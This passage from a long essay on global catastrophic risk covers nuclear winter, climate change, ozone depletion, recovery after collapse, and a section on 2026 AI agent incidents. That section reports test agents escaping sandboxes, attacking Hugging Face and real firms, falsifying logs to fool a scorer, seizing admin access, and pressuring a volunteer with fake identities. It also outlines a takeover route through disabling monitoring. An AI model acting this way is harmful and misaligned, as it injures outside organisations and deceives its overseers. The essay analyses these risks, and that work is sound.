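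The second row depends on how the war starts, so one figure for the chance of escalation cannot apply to every near miss. Leaders who believed hundreds of missiles were coming would probably respond with a large attack, so a launch on a mistaken warning could be very likely to become a full exchange. A single torpedo from a submarine such as B-59 would give governments more chance to stop the escalation.

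The last row is the hardest to estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats. Xia's calculations offer some support for the first point. Australia could still feed its people in the worst scenario because its wheat would suffer much less than crops elsewhere, and New Zealand would also do better than most countries. Refugees and the loss of imported fuel and machinery could change that. CISAC points to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, which had similar but more extreme effects and wiped out about 75% of known species. Darkness and cold can therefore cause extinctions on a huge scale, but humans can store food and heat buildings, which those species could not do.

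Such an alarm is serious even if the chance of extinction is remote. If a nuclear winter would starve 5.3 billion people, a one-in-80 chance of causing one amounts to about 66 million expected deaths.

### How severe climate change could be

Climate change is already happening, but how far it will go and what it will do are uncertain. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming this century of about 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments met their pledges in full. These are central projections, and the argument for treating climate change as a possible global catastrophe rests largely on the chance that the outcome will be worse.

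Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, led a 2022 paper, *Climate Endgame*, which argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases of climate change. Kemp (2023) makes the same argument in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. In a survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), more than 60% of respondents expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than 10% of the references to temperature rises in IPCC reports concerned warming that high.

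Part of the danger is that the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than scientists expect. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's latest assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Kemp writes that the chance of at least 4.5°C is 18%, which seems high beside those ranges. If the likely range covers two thirds of the probability and the rest is split evenly, the chance of more than 4°C is about 17%, so the chance of more than 4.5°C must be lower. But even a 10% chance of such a bad outcome would be large.

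Warming could also set off changes that cause further warming. Kemp cites one basic model in which low clouds that reflect sunlight break up, adding about 8°C to existing warming. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that this happened at a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's, and that the modellers reported substantial uncertainties. The model is a reason to study the possibility further, but weak evidence that it will happen.

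Kemp also argues that societies can break down under much smaller changes. Droughts and shifts in climate appear to have helped end dozens of states and empires, though many others survived similar stress. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during another of apparently similar severity. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had weakened the city before the second drought.

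Governments might counter global warming by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but they would have to keep replacing the particles. If a nuclear war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming could arrive within a few years. Kemp thinks spraying would make the typical outcome of climate change milder but the worst outcome more severe.

The argument that extinction is very unlikely starts with the variety of places where people live. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He cites a heat-stress study in which some coastal and high-altitude areas stay cool enough for people even after 20°C of warming. The philosopher William MacAskill finds it hard to see how climate change could lead directly even to the collapse of civilisation, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe no direct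 route from warming to extinction.

Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, replies that a place can be cool enough to live in without having the soil or rainfall to grow food. People might also fail to do what they needed to survive, even if they could. Kemp calls the estimates by Ord and MacAskill unconvincing and objects that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is too vague to use. But neither critic explains in detail how extinction would happen. Kemp cites the writer Mark Lynas for the view that warming of 5 to 6°C or more could end in extinction, yet Baum quotes Lynas as saying that extinction is unlikely even with the heat of a five-degree world.

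The evidence therefore supports a very low chance of extinction from warming itself, though not a precise figure such as 1 in 1,000. It is much less reassuring about disasters short of extinction. Some recent findings are encouraging. Cheaper renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenario increasingly unlikely, and the IPCC has lowered its estimate of the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4°C. But in successive reports, the IPCC has also raised its estimates of the risks from any given amount of warming.

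### Baum's comparison

Seth Baum, who helped compile the list of 60 nuclear incidents, wrote his 2024 paper partly in response to S. J. Beard and colleagues (2021). They claimed that nuclear winter had a clear and credible mechanism for causing a global catastrophe and that climate change had none. Baum thinks they held climate change to a stricter standard than nuclear winter.

The research that made nuclear winter famous used a simple model, which suggested in 1983 that temperatures could fall by as much as 35°C, enough to bring winter weather in summer. Later three-dimensional models of the atmosphere put the drop at around 10°C, and some scientists proposed the milder name "nuclear autumn". When the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that the cold would devastate farming, his source was a private communication with two people. Researchers have since used proper crop models, but they have hardly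 studied the effects on economies and politics.

Baum then separates extreme scenarios from moderate ones. An extreme nuclear winter would make normal farming impossible, and extreme warming would expose people to more heat than the human body can tolerate. It is easy to see how either could cause mass death, although heated or cooled buildings and emergency food might save many people. A moderate nuclear winter or a few degrees of warming would strain societies without making survival physically impossible. Whether billions died would depend on how governments, markets and armies reacted.

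This is why Baum finds that much of the uncertainty about climate change comes from its moderate scenarios. Suppose a drought cuts several countries' harvests by 10%. If exporters keep selling and governments help the poor, the result may be high prices and some hunger. If exporters instead ban sales, importing countries may face riots, and a government that is losing control may start a war. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes similar reactions after a "limited" nuclear exchange, in which rising food prices and failures of water and power could overwhelm governments far from the fighting. Xia's results support Baum, since 47 million tonnes of soot could starve billions or nobody, depending on how people shared the remaining food.

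Baum also argues that uncertainty is a reason to take a danger more seriously. A global catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some threshold. If the central estimate lies below the threshold, a wider spread of possible outcomes usually makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, in invented units, that severity follows a bell curve centred on 1 and a catastrophe begins at 4. The chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1% if the standard deviation is 1, and about 6.7% if it is 2. Two people with the same central forecast could therefore disagree fifty-fold about the chance of a catastrophe.

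One limit of the argument is that more uncertainty lowers the chance of a catastrophe if the central estimate is already above the threshold. Baum would also count a danger as a global catastrophic risk until somebody shows that it could pass the threshold only in trivially rare cases, which would include many poorly understood dangers. He accepts that two dangers can both qualify and still differ greatly in size. His comparison counters the claim that climate change does not belong on the list, but it does not show that warming is as dangerous as nuclear war.

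Warming is also more gradual than nuclear winter. This gives people more time to adapt, but it may give them less reason to act at any particular moment. Baum leaves open which effect is stronger.

### Whether a slow danger can have a near miss

A nuclear false alarm ends within minutes, but warming has no comparable moment when the danger passes. A slow danger can still have a near miss if events were leading to a specified catastrophe and something stopped them. How near the miss was depends on how many years were left before the catastrophe and how hard it would have been to change course.

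Ozone depletion is the best test. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans. The gases drifted up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists described the danger in 1974, thirteen years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated the "world avoided", in which production of these gases kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost two thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitudes in summer had more than doubled by about 2060. A near miss needs a stated outcome and the steps that would have led to it, and the simulation provides both. However, the loss of most of the ozone layer was still decades away when governments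 acted. By the usual definition, this was a slow near miss for that outcome. It would not count under the narrower definition that Tinsley and her colleagues use, because deliberate policy, not chance, prevented the disaster.

Luck mattered more in a case that the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen raised in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine. Crutzen said that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

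Industry never did what Crutzen's example describes, so the example is not a near miss. But it shows that the world had time to respond to the real danger partly because of a chemical fact that nobody had considered when choosing the gases. Because that was luck, the safety record gives little assurance about the next new chemical.

It is less clear that losing the ozone layer would have been a global catastrophe, with billions of deaths. Newman's team simulated the atmosphere, but not famine or disease. Nuclear war is a partial comparison, since its soot would heat the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* found that a war between India and Pakistan could remove 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026)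 estimates that such a war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. That is far fewer deaths than a famine would cause. The world avoided would have lost more ozone for much longer, but to be as catastrophic as nuclear winter, it would probably have had to do most of its harm through crops and ocean life.

Climate change has no equally good example of a near miss so far. Renewable energy is getting cheaper, but the world has not clearly escaped the highest emissions scenario. Kemp notes that cumulative emissions up to 2023 had followed that scenario more closely than any other, and the concentration of greenhouse gases is still rising. If emissions fall to zero before severe damage occurs, historians may eventually call the early twenty-first century a near miss, but it is too early to do so now.

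Tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself, make the judgment harder still. Kemp discusses 16 such parts, six of which are likely to tip at between 1.5 and 2°C of warming. He puts the threshold for irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet at about 2°C and says that returning to today's temperature would not bring the present ice back. Nobody knows the exact thresholds, and an ice sheet can take centuries to melt, so people could cross a threshold without noticing.

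Suppose scientists think that the threshold for an ice sheet is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3°C, and that passing it commits the ice to melting. If warming peaked at 1.8°C and then fell to 1.4°C, there would be a 40% chance that the threshold lay below 1.8°C and the loss had already begun, even though many people would call this a narrow escape. It also matters which catastrophe was supposedly avoided, because losing an ice sheet would flood coasts over centuries without threatening extinction. A list of near misses for slow dangers could therefore include some unrecognised disasters, a mistake that is hardly possible with a false alarm.

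## Whether AI incidents are near misses for AI takeover

AI takeover has never happened, so any evidence from experience must come from events that stopped short of it. Several candidates from the summer of 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. In July, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another company. Within weeks, Anthropic, a rival developer, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against real targets.

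### What a near miss for takeover would require

An event is a near miss for AI takeover only if the systems involved were capable of gaining control over far more than one computer network and keeping it while people tried to take it back. Their behaviour must have been directed towards such control, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal. There must also have been a barrier, such as an alarm or an alert employee, without which they would have had a real chance of succeeding.

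Three other kinds of event are easy to confuse with a near miss for takeover. In an accident, a system does harm but its behaviour isn't aimed at gaining control, as when a faulty program deletes a hospital's records. In misuse, a person directs the system, so any power gained goes to that person. A warning shows that a barrier can fail, but nothing present could have used the failure to take over. For example, a bank that finds its vault open one morning with nothing missing has had a warning, but if robbers were in the building that night, it has had a near miss for a robbery.

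"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel uses it for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That could include losing control of a single system for a few hours. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the same article, thinks significant losses of control are already happening, which could be true even if no incident has come close to a takeover.

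### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended.

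In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In a technical report published the same day in August, OpenAI states that the agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories.

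The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. In their written reasoning, however, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

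On either account, the aim was to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that investigators noticed were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people, though people would have read the same records.

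OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many of the runs stopped together around the start of 12 July, including those of every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, alerted by a further intrusion into its own systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents left behind. They used it to regain administrator access and then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's cloud computers. Staff stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the cluster. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the model that had driven the attack.

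### Three breached organisations and a British test

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

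In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually identified the company as real but continued, and Anthropic mentions no safeguard that interrupted it. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it before the package registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped on its own once it had evidence that the target was real.

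Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That explanation fits a model that believed everything was a simulation better than it fits Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a company was real. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after failing to abort its run.

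AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge on seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

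The volunteer refused to approve the code. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task, but cannot say whether or when the agent treated its targets as real. No agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

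| Incident | Means to gain and keep wide control | Apparent aim | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, only parts of one company's systems | Learn how a test was scored | Many runs stopped, then Hugging Face cut off access |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems | No, though agents controlled a cluster of computers | Solve a security test | An alert, then action by staff |
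| Anthropic's three breaches | No | Find a flag | Automatic defences in one case, the model itself in another |
| AISI's runs | No | Solve a security challenge | A volunteer's refusal and a traffic alert |

### How near these incidents came

No incident in the table meets the first condition. There is more disagreement about whether the agents' behaviour was aimed at the kind of control a takeover needs.

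Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes the more alarming view. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes how the rest might happen. Agents secretly set themselves up inside an AI company and disable the monitoring that might find them. They bring newer, more capable models into the group, while the company hands over more and more of its work. Eventually governments and armies depend on systems the group controls. In August, she thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

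A takeover by this route would have to defeat several barriers that failed in July, including the separation of agents from one another and from the internet, the accuracy of the records, and the attention of staff. The intrusion of 19 July is especially relevant because the agents used access that other agents had gained and that remained after those agents' runs ended.

"More than 50% of the way" measures distance, not probability. As an invented example, suppose a takeover takes eight steps and the July agents completed five. If each remaining step has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of completing all three is one in 1,000. If a secret foothold makes the remaining steps easier, so that each has a one-in-two chance, the chance of completing all three is one in eight. People who agree on how far the agents got can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 100 about the chance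 of a takeover.

On the more sceptical reading, the incidents show software pursuing a narrow goal too hard. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. A reader who replied to Cotra made a similar point, that hiding information can simply be a useful way to complete a task. The agents had no income, territory or armed force, and OpenAI could shut down the models they ran on. Another reader listed possible routes to a takeover, such as a robot coup or the release of a biological weapon, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months.

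Several agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. This counts against the idea that they were trying to survive. But their willingness to risk their own runs also made the project harder to stop, because it could continue without any single agent.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. In its later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards help, although OpenAI was testing its own. It is less reassuring about Cotra's route, which begins inside an AI developer, where staff sometimes run the most capable models without those safeguards.

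A narrow goal doesn't rule out a takeover. In Shulman and Thornley's argument, a system doesn't need to value power for its own sake, only to have an unintended goal that power would serve. The July agents collected passwords and administrator rights because these served their goal. But they had no use for lasting control over people, since they only needed to deceive a scoring program for a few days. The July incident was therefore a warning about takeover rather than a near miss for one, although the developer did briefly lose control of part of its own computers.

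That judgment could change with better evidence. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They also had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Published counts of these incidents cover different things, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of a takeover from how often they happen, even for someone who considers them near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's total of documented cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California filed in November, which contains two totals for OpenAI alone. No court has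 tested either total. The largest figure comes from Mills (2026), a *Scoop* article on investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Agents that defied users, escaped tests or faked results | 44 |
| IBTimes UK | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public | 27 |
| IBTimes UK | Losses of control that OpenAI had reported to investigators | More than 80 |
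| Hindustan Times | Reported losses of control in the 30 days to 7 August | 11.3 a day, or about 340 |
| Mills | Security incidents under investigation | Tens of thousands |

Knowing the number of trials does not solve the problem. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is some 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. The two organisations used different tasks, gave their agents different instructions and counted different things. Even within AISI's test, the rate varied by model, with unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also unclear whether 700 agents sharing a message board count as 700 cases or one, just as it is unclear whether to count several incidents from the Cuban missile crisis separately.

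The risk from AI also changes much faster than the risk from nuclear weapons. Hellman could treat the decades since 1955 as repeated trials of roughly the same risk, but AI models improve within months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a group of agents like the July one might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. This is one executive's forecast, and taking over the internet would still fall short of lasting control over humanity's future. But if he is roughly right, a rate based on the agents of 2025 would be of little use in 2027.

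A simple model shows how much a changing risk matters. Let r be the present chance of a takeover per month, and suppose, purely for illustration, that it has been doubling every four months. While the chance is small, the total risk in the whole of the past is then about

r × 4 / ln 2 ≈ 5.8r

A safe record, however long, is no more reassuring than about six safe months at today's level of risk. If the doubling continues, the next 12 months will carry seven times as much risk as the entire past. But if developers add safeguards faster than capabilities grow, the risk could fall, and past incidents would then make the future look more dangerous than it is.

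Concealment makes the record even less reliable. People learn within the hour that a warning of a missile attack was false, because no missiles arrive, but a failed attempt by AI systems to gain control might leave no visible trace. Even agents that were not hiding from people went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and the company found it in late July. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it had rated critical but had discovered only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Cotra fears that future agents could hide their tracks so well that people never get an equally clear warning again.

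Suppose there are 100 serious incidents in one year and developers detect 80% of them. The next year there are 200, but the agents are better at hiding and developers detect only 20%. The recorded number halves from 80 to 40 while the true number doubles. A rising count can mislead too, because it may only mean that developers are searching more. Anthropic found its breaches only when it looked for them.

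People can also blame AI for something it did not do. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The causes appear to have been a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and a router installation.

Finally, estimates of the probability of AI takeover can't be calibrated against past cases, because no industry has a record of machines seizing control from people. Turchin's shortcut for nuclear war, which uses the ratio of accidents to near misses in other industries, therefore can't be applied. Probability estimates for AI catastrophe rest mostly on arguments about how future systems will behave.

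### What developers and governments did afterwards

OpenAI had warnings before July. In May its agents were already leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the store out of service. Engineers removed the shared password and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to communicate.

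Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs as signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The sequence resembles the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, when engineers repaired one fault and another appeared elsewhere. But an agent under test, unlike a faulty computer chip, searches for the next weakness.

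The attack itself led to much stronger precautions. OpenAI shut down the model, cut its research systems' access to the internet and promised to monitor agents' reasoning more closely. It also adopted a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it published six reports in September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised. AISI is introducing live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that its tasks can be solved.

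The lesson spread more slowly between organisations. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test happened from 25 to 28 July, several days after OpenAI announced its own incident. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough.

In October, two months after OpenAI named impossible tasks as a cause, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents one. It told them to obtain the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand report in Russian. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents reportedly detected the switch and found the real server again.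 Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

OpenAI's new defences had mixed results. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours. If that is accurate, detection had become much faster since July, when it took days, but OpenAI's ability to act on an alarm had not improved as much.

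Governments moved more slowly. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them, but their declaration imposed no rules. California went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem.

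Legal pressure may make developers more careful, but it could also make them less open. Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from organisations that chose to publish it or to let investigators in. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from doing the same affected some of their wording and redactions. METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

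## Whether civilisation would recover from a disaster that left survivors

Nuclear winter and extreme warming would probably leave survivors. Parfit's conclusion about extinction depends on the assumption that such survivors would rebuild, and some people use the same assumption to set priorities. They hold that the very long-run future matters far more than anything else, and that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its prospects much as before. If both claims are true, preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than preventing disasters that leave survivors.

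In his 2015 post for GiveWell, Nick Beckstead associates this view with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and some effective altruists. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who argued that enough people would survive most catastrophes to preserve the species, for instance in bunkers stocked with food and medicine. Muehlhauser thought superintelligent machines were different, because they could seek out any humans who threatened their goals.

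### Beckstead's reply

Beckstead accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. For almost every danger he knows of, he thinks a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than extinction. He also thinks survivors might never fully recover, though he guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not. The risk that such a disaster poses to the long-run future is

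P(disaster) × P(no recovery, given the disaster)

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this century, and its survivors have a 3% chance of never recovering. The chance that it happens and civilisation never recovers is then 0.3%, which threatens the long-run future as much as a 0.3% chance of extinction does. Although the survivors would almost certainly recover, the disaster matters this much because it is about 33 times as likely as that extinction.

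This simplifies by treating a failure to recover as being as bad as extinction. If people farmed by hand for another million years, their lives would still have value. If their future were worth half of what humanity could otherwise have had, the disaster would count for 0.15%.

Beckstead gives no figure for the chance of recovery. William MacAskill puts it at 95% or more after a very severe catastrophe, given today's natural resources, and at below 90% if people had already used up the easily reached fossil fuels. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that it happens and civilisation does not recover is up to 0.5%, or more than 1% without those fuels.

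Recovery is in doubt mainly because nobody knows what caused the rapid progress of the past few centuries. Beckstead found that most researchers study why the Industrial Revolution happened in Europe and not in Asia, rather than why it happened at all. The historian David Christian told him that some general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Christian pointed to four parts of the world that had little contact with one another and developed along similar lines at different speeds, though he warned that other historians might disagree. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution required an unusual European culture of experiment, distrust of authority and interest in practical uses for science. He argues that without it, other countries would never have developed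 antibiotics or computers.

Survivors would probably find their way back to industry if Christian is right, but on Mokyr's view they might rebuild farms and cities without regaining modern science. Even then, they might not need the luck that led to the first Industrial Revolution, because unlike people before it, they would know that engines and antibiotics are possible.

Beckstead also describes how progress might stop. Scientists learn many of their methods in person from other scientists, and fairly few places are strong in innovative research. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or end scientific culture altogether. During a long stall, a second catastrophe might strike, or people might use up resources before finding substitutes. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches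 and survived, the owner still could not be confident that it would grow into a great redwood.

A disaster might also improve humanity's prospects. Survivors might treat it as a warning and prepare for worse, or they might have more time to mature before anyone developed the most dangerous technologies. Beckstead doubts that these benefits outweigh the harm, though he admits he would find this hard to justify formally. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when they argue for better defences against disease, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A disaster could also set back social progress as much as technology, which would make the extra time of little use.

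Replying to the post, Carl Shulman wrote that the two risks are often similar in size, but that size alone does not show where extra money would do the most good. He argued that institutions mostly give extinction no extra priority for its long-run effects, so they may have overlooked good ways to prevent it. Beckstead answered that both kinds of disaster receive about equally little attention.

Beckstead suggests that advanced AI may be an exception, because extinction caused by a powerful system with the wrong values might be about as likely as a lesser AI disaster. If each has a 1% chance, and survivors of the lesser disaster have a 3% chance of never recovering, the lesser disaster adds only 0.03 percentage points to the 1% risk from extinction. Civilisation also would not recover from an AI takeover that left people alive, because a takeover is by definition lasting.

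### How many deaths would lead to extinction

The claim that extinction is much less likely than a disaster with survivors depends on the survivors not dying out soon afterwards. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation of such a collapse. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and effective government, for more than six months.

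| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | The chance passes 50% somewhere in this range |

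A commenter on the EA Forum version of her post gives her figure for the second case as 1% to 10% and considers it too high. The commenter points out that about 800 million people were alive in 1750, and that yields of some major crops have since risen by more than 600%. A nuclear winter would make farming harder, but survivors would know far more about farming than people did in 1750.

Rodriguez begins by estimating that it would take 100 to 1,000 people to repopulate the Earth. She notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Another reader objects that her argument addresses only genetic diversity. A group of 350 could be diverse enough and still die out in a drought.

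Survivors would be safer because they would live in many separate places. If each of n groups independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. The next table gives her results for eight million survivors, on the very pessimistic assumption that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
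| 800 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out, so she thinks the real risk is much lower than the last two rows suggest. A bigger problem, which she acknowledges, is that the groups' fates may be linked, like the barriers to a mistaken launch. A long winter or a persistent disease could threaten many groups at once. If something has a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. She replies that it is hard to think of a catastrophe that would leave survivors but affect every region equally, and Xia's results for Australia support her.

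Survivors would also have time to learn to farm, hunt or fish. In the first case, if civilisation did collapse, Rodriguez expects fighting over the remaining food to reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. Those left could live on leftover supplies for a year to a decade or more while they learned. Between one and two billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and she expects more than 50 million of them to be able to keep farming.

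Survivors might not know how to stay alive in their surroundings. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, but they died in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and easily found almost all of it. That is encouraging, though reading about how to catch a seal doesn't give someone the skill to do it.

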